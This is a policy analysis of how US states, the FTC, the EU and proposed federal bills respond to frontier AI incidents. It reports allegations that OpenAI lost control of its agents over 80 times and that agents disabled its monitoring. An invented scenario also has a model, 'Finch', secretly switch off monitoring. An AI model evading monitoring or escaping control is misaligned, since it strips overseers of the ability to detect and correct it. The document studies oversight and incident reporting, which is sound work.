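In early August, the fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling him to preserve documents and halt certain high-risk cyber tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Their letter could not force him to halt anything. Alabama went further the same month by issuing a subpoena, announced in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

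**California.** Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena about model security at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then OpenAI had sent notices about its models' behaviour to 100 outside organisations. Bonta sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. According to the state, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages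 to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes the state's allegations about its conduct. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added.

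The complaint's title page cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public, and courts have long applied it to harms such as pollution. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, the state could use it to argue that OpenAI also broke SB 53, but news reports of the suit mention no such claim.

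Bonta could plausibly have relied on SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements and breaking its own policies, both of which SB 53 can punish in some circumstances. Under the older laws, though, he does not have to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk. He can also ask for much more than money. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

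The size of those penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, a defendant would owe $200,000, which the company in the earlier example earns in under three minutes. If it counted a million misled customers, the total would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on some 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh. An old consumer law could therefore cost an AI company more than the EU's maximum fine, but nobody can predict the amount with much confidence.

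The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and confirmed it on September 30. Officials are looking for unfair or deceptive acts and for harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. They also planned to ask METR for information. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency had sent subpoenas to both companies by mid-October.

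**The European Union.** The Commission is the only authority in the table acting under a law written for AI. In October it asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On December 6 the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

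The Commission would have to overcome the Act's disputed research exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for an attack in July, because the power to fine began on August 2. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk management continued after that date.

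The attorney general's investigation under older American laws led OpenAI to say that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, an important figure that SB 53 does not require developers to report. But the investigation began only after a public scandal, and the suit came four months after the attack. Consumer law also depends heavily on what a company has told the public, so a company that made no safety promises would be harder to sue for deception, even if it were more dangerous. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that disabled its monitoring, which may lead other developers to publish less.

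### Who could stop a model

None of these cases has stopped a model. The California suit may come closest, because a judge could bar OpenAI from running certain tests until it improved its containment. But the state would first have to persuade the court, and a frontier developer can train and replace a model while a lawsuit is under way.

The vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to build in a full-shutdown mechanism before they started training. It would also have given the attorney general access to their unredacted safety plans. SB 53 includes neither measure.

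OpenAI is a special case because a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls it can halt a release. This power comes from the agreements behind OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, which KQED notes was tied to an agreement with Bonta. The committee could act faster than a court, but its members belong to the same organisation as the people they would have to stop. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, cites the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the nonprofit may not be exercising enough independent oversight.

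An EU order to withdraw a model from the market would do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research. A recall also cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above SB 53's thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists the sources of risk that would qualify: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls. The government would have to convince a judge in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft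 AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives novices strong help with making a pathogen. Nobody is known to be planning an attack, and a novice would need six months to carry one out. The danger is severe, but a judge might not call it imminent. The evaluator might reach the same conclusion and decide that it did not have to notify the department. The word "imminent" in the bill could therefore keep officials from learning about the model and from stopping it.

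The requirement that harm be imminent fits a model that is already attacking a power grid much better than a model whose developer is about to release it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, even if the first attack is a year away. A bill would handle this case better if the test were whether the release could be reversed rather than how soon the harm would come.

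Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. That is plausible, because the government can currently improvise, as it did when it used export controls to limit access to Mythos. If Congress said that officials could block a model "only" under the new test, a company could challenge such measures in court. The draft would also override some state laws.

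The bill has one advantage over the European power. It covers a model's use as well as its release, so it might reach a dangerous model that a company kept in-house. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" but said after the criticism that it would rewrite the part on state laws.

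### How much proof a stop order should require

The best reason for a high bar is that officials will make mistakes. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan points out that OpenAI's federal plan relies on qualified assessors and evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control. If developers released 20 models a year and one was dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag about three models a year, two of them safe.

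Officials could also abuse the power. An administration that could halt a model on mere suspicion might use safety as a pretext for acting against a developer in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, or for helping a favoured competitor. Requiring officials to show a judge evidence offers some protection against this.

If the company in the earlier example earned half its revenue from one model, a 30-day halt would cost it about $1.6 billion, more than the largest possible EU fine, and its customers would be unable to use the model. It is reasonable to require more proof for such an order than for a $1 million penalty.

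However, the company can usually recover from a delay, while a catastrophe may be permanent. If a halt costs $1.6 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1.6%. A court that asked whether disaster was more likely than not would let the company go ahead even if the chance were 40%. The calculation is crude because it counts revenue that would only be delayed or go to a competitor, but correcting for that would strengthen the case for a halt.

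Aviation regulators have faced the same choice. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, the FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the planes the next day, after many other countries had already done so. The FAA could study a crash before deciding, but a regulator of catastrophic AI risk may have to decide before any disaster has happened.

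The proof required could depend on how long the halt lasts. An official with reasonable evidence of a catastrophic danger might order a two-week pause, and then have to convince a judge to extend it. Two weeks would give a second team time to check the test results, which should clear many of the models that the first test wrongly flagged. OpenAI has shown that a developer can bear a pause of this length. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI chose both dates itself, but under a legal power an official would decide when the pause started and a judge might decide when it ended.

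A pause should also cover internal use, at least for models that might escape control or help steal their own weights. If an order stopped only the release, hundreds of employees and thousands of AI agents could keep using the model while officials worked out whether it was safe.

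## Sharing, combining and updating the records

An official who wanted to pause a model for two weeks would need evidence about that model, and no authority holds all of it. Suppose an invented company, Alder, trains its first frontier model, which staff call Finch, in early 2027, when the California, New York and Illinois laws will all be in effect. Alder earned more than $500 million in 2026, plans to sell the model in Europe, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and follows every rule.

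| Date in 2027 | Event | Who holds a record | What identifies it | Could another authority match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | An Alder subsidiary rents 100,000 chips in Virginia | Only the cloud provider | An account number and the subsidiary's name | No |
| January 25 | Alder notifies the EU that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | The AI Office | Alder's name and probably "Finch" | By company, if the AI Office shared it |
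| February 1 | Alder registers and starts training | New York's DIGIT office and the Illinois emergency management agency | Alder's legal and business names | By company only |
| From March | Staff use Finch internally | Cal OES, DIGIT and the Illinois agency, if Alder assesses the risk | Alder's name; the laws require no model name | By company only, unless Alder names the model |
| April 14 | Finch secretly switches off monitoring for three hours; no harm follows | The same three offices and the Illinois attorney general, if Alder sees a materially increased catastrophic risk | Alder's name and the date | By company and date |
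| July 6 | Alder releases the model as "Alder 5" | Anyone who reads Alder's website; the AI Office can request more | "Alder 5" | By product name, but nothing links it to Finch |

No official has the earliest record, because American rules do not require cloud providers to report American customers. Even if the provider shared that record voluntarily, someone would still have to find out that Alder owns the subsidiary.

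By April the useful facts are split between Europe and the United States. The AI Office knows roughly how much computation Alder planned to use for Finch, but the Code doesn't require Alder to report an isolated near miss. The three states know that one of Alder's models hid what it was doing, but they don't have to ask which one on their reporting forms. In July Finch's name changes to Alder 5, and no rule requires Alder to disclose that they are the same model.

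Cal OES could solve some of these problems by phoning Alder. New York and Illinois require the company to name three people who will receive questions from the state and other government bodies, but the lists those states publish leave out the contact details. California has no company filing of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so Cal OES would have to ask New York or Illinois for the details.

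### Who may pass a record on

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets Cal OES and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports they may send do not include the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which the law restricts to "personnel with a specific need to know". A lawyer could argue that a federal tester has such a need, but a cautious official at Cal OES would probably not send the summary.

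The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same list of recipients and the same gap. New York allows much freer sharing. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and must consider sending them to the state attorney general.

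This difference matters most for CAISI, which has the expertise to test models. If a summary showed that Finch could evade monitoring, Cal OES would have no clear authority to forward it to CAISI. DIGIT could forward its own copy, so state records may come to reach federal testers mainly through New York.

New York could also send records to California, but it is unclear whether they would stay confidential there. New York's exemption applies to its own public-records law, while California's covers reports that developers submit to Cal OES. The two states should settle this before they exchange sensitive records.

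Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets and source code and to request only data that is "strictly necessary", but they can still issue warnings. The European Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if a confidentiality agreement gives adequate protection. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that the EU could use this power to share incident reports with American officials. It is less clear which American officials would qualify, since CAISI tests models but does not regulate them, and DIGIT and Cal OES are state bodies.

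An American office that sends material to the European Commission should also check who could read it, including any developer the Commission accuses. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces an EU regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. The regulation includes rules on access to the case file and on confidential information.

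Article 78 also requires officials to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Suppose the AI Office obtains Alder's monitoring logs in 2027 for a compliance check and closes the case in 2028. If another company's model behaves like Alder's in 2029, the office may no longer have Alder's logs for comparison. It could presumably keep its own written findings. It could also reduce the problem by stating in its original request that it needs the data to track systemic risk over time as well.

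The American state laws have no such deletion rule, and officials can use an incident report to build a case against the company that filed it. In Illinois the attorney general receives every report directly. This makes it easier to combine records, but it may lead companies to put less in their reports. None of the three laws gives state officials access to the ownership checks that data centres carry out under the November export rule.

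Developers could also warn one another directly. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asks for "legal certainty" that developers may share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. She notes that existing protections in cybersecurity typically cover narrow facts about threats, and that competitors could use a broader channel to coordinate the timing of model releases. It seems safe to share a description of how Finch disabled its monitor, but not Alder's release schedule.

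### What a common identifier would add

Financial regulators had a similar problem in 2008, when they struggled to work out who was exposed to the failed bank Lehman Brothers and its many subsidiaries. They later backed a 20-character code for each legal entity, and more than two million organisations now have one. The same code could identify Alder and its subsidiary in every record, but models would need their own codes.

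Alder could assign Finch a code when it committed to the training run, then put the code on the chip contract, the EU notice, the quarterly summaries, the incident report and the release documents. Each saved version could have a suffix, and a model that Alder derived from Finch could list Finch's code as its parent. The codes should be random, because a competitor could use sequential codes to estimate the number of Alder's training runs, as Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production during the Second World War.

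With such a code, an official could connect the April incident to the July release without knowing either of the model's names. The code would not make anyone share a record. A company might also give a slightly modified model a new code to separate it from a bad history, so the rules would have to specify when a model needs a new code and make the parent field compulsory.

Incidents need common identification numbers too. If Alder's near miss were the only incident reported in 2027, California, New York and Illinois would each count one incident in their annual reports. Those reports are anonymised, so a reader who added them up could easily conclude that there had been three. A common identification number would let the offices publish a single total.

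Khan points out that the state laws, the EU code and voluntary American commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. These differences are a bigger problem between the United States and Europe than among the three states, which define a critical safety incident in almost the same words and whose reporting forms must cover the same four items. The states could therefore agree on a joint form fairly easily, using the OECD's categories where possible to help match European records.

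New York could adopt a rule adding the model's code, the cause and the repair to its form. SB 53 lists what California's form must include and doesn't forbid other questions, so Cal OES could at least add optional ones. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency already receives incident reports and internal-use summaries through one portal. If both included the model's code, it could match them without another agency's help.

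Illinois requires large developers to publish the risk summaries for released models in a machine-readable format. But the law does not specify common fields, so software could read two companies' summaries without being able to compare them.

### Who can change the definitions

Better questions on a form can cover only events that companies have to report, and the power to change the list of those events differs from law to law.

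| Law | Who can change which models and companies it covers | Who can change what companies report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The Legislature |
| RAISE Act | The Legislature, with yearly reports from DIGIT starting in 2028 | The Legislature for the definition of an incident; DIGIT can add other reporting duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The General Assembly, with yearly reports from the emergency management agency starting by 2029 | The General Assembly for incidents; the agency can ask for more in the registration statement |
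| EU AI Act | The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold | EU legislators for the definition of a serious incident, though the Commission publishes its interpretation |

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must give its first advice on the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. It does not have to review any other definitions, so Governor Newsom had to use an executive order to ask for advice on the definition of a critical safety incident.

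An agency that can change a rule may still be slow to do so. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology develops, but the 10^25 figure is still under review.

LawAI would let Cal OES add kinds of incident by regulation. Khan is wary of agencies that revise their own standards, because the companies with the most technical knowledge can continuously influence those agencies. She wants public consultation and a reasoned basis for each change. Legislators could also let Cal OES add kinds of incident but not remove them, so that lobbying could delay an improvement but not weaken the existing rule.

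### Accepting a federal reporting standard

All three states can let a federal standard replace their own incident reporting. In California, Cal OES would first adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules and aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard would satisfy California's incident-reporting section, but failing to meet it would violate state law. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

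| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state accept an equivalent standard? | No, but it may | No, but it may | Yes |
| What must the standard include? | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | The same | The same, plus equivalent outside audits |
| Which state duties can it replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the Act, as far as the federal standard covers it |
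| Does the state still receive reports? | Not necessarily | Yes, at the same time as federal officials | Not necessarily |

Because guidance can qualify, California could give legal force to a voluntary federal standard. A developer could withdraw its declaration but would then have to follow the state's rules again. New York's requirement to send copies is a sensible addition, since California could otherwise lose access to reports about companies based there.

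If California widened its definition of an incident, a federal standard that used the current definition would probably no longer be equivalent. Companies relying on that standard would have to start reporting to Cal OES again. The procedure therefore lets California raise its requirements without waiting for Congress.

### OpenAI's proposal for a national law

OpenAI wants Congress to go further and replace the state laws. Under its approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", states would first develop similar rules, Congress would adopt them nationally, and the federal law would then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other subjects, such as child safety and electricity. The proposal describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as a foundation for federal law. It adds annual audits for all large developers and a larger role for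 CAISI.

OpenAI's proposed reporting duty would be broader than SB 53's because it would include unauthorised access to sensitive model weights, apparently even if nobody was hurt. It would also be narrower because it covers only incidents involving deployed models, so Alder would not have to report what Finch did in April. The proposal would partly fill this gap with periodic outside assessments of internal models, whose findings would go to CAISI. OpenAI published it on June 2, before the Hugging Face attack, and has since asked California for stronger rules.

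Khan adds that developers cannot observe incidents once they have released a model's weights for anyone to download. The duty would therefore work best for models that a company has released but still runs on its own servers.

The best argument for a national law is that it could create an office able to use the reports. California, New York and Illinois now each need specialists from the same small pool, and each sees only part of Alder's trail. One federal office could receive every record, assign the codes and consult government weapons experts. Khan estimates that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what Congress gave its predecessor in 2024. Developers would also complete only one American form.

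Her main objection is that Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI may need years to develop tests and train assessors. Suppose Congress overrode the states in June 2027 and the federal reporting rule started in June 2029. If Finch disabled its monitoring again in those two years, Alder would have no duty to tell any American authority. A two-year gap is not a pessimistic guess, given how long CISA has taken with its cyber-incident rule.

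Khan also says Congress would have to define "the same frontier safety risks" precisely, or companies and states would spend years in court over which state laws survived. She expects the override to be especially hard to revisit once it is law. A weak definition could therefore last much longer in federal law than in California, where the governor's advisers proposed a broader one four months after the Hugging Face attack. If Congress copied the present definition and barred the states from improving on it, a similar attack might again go unreported.

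The states can adopt a common form or model code without a federal override. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states require more, although companies would then have to follow several rules if the states diverged. If Congress does override the states, it could borrow SB 53's condition that a state duty gives way only while an equivalent federal duty is in force, so that Alder would always have someone to report to.
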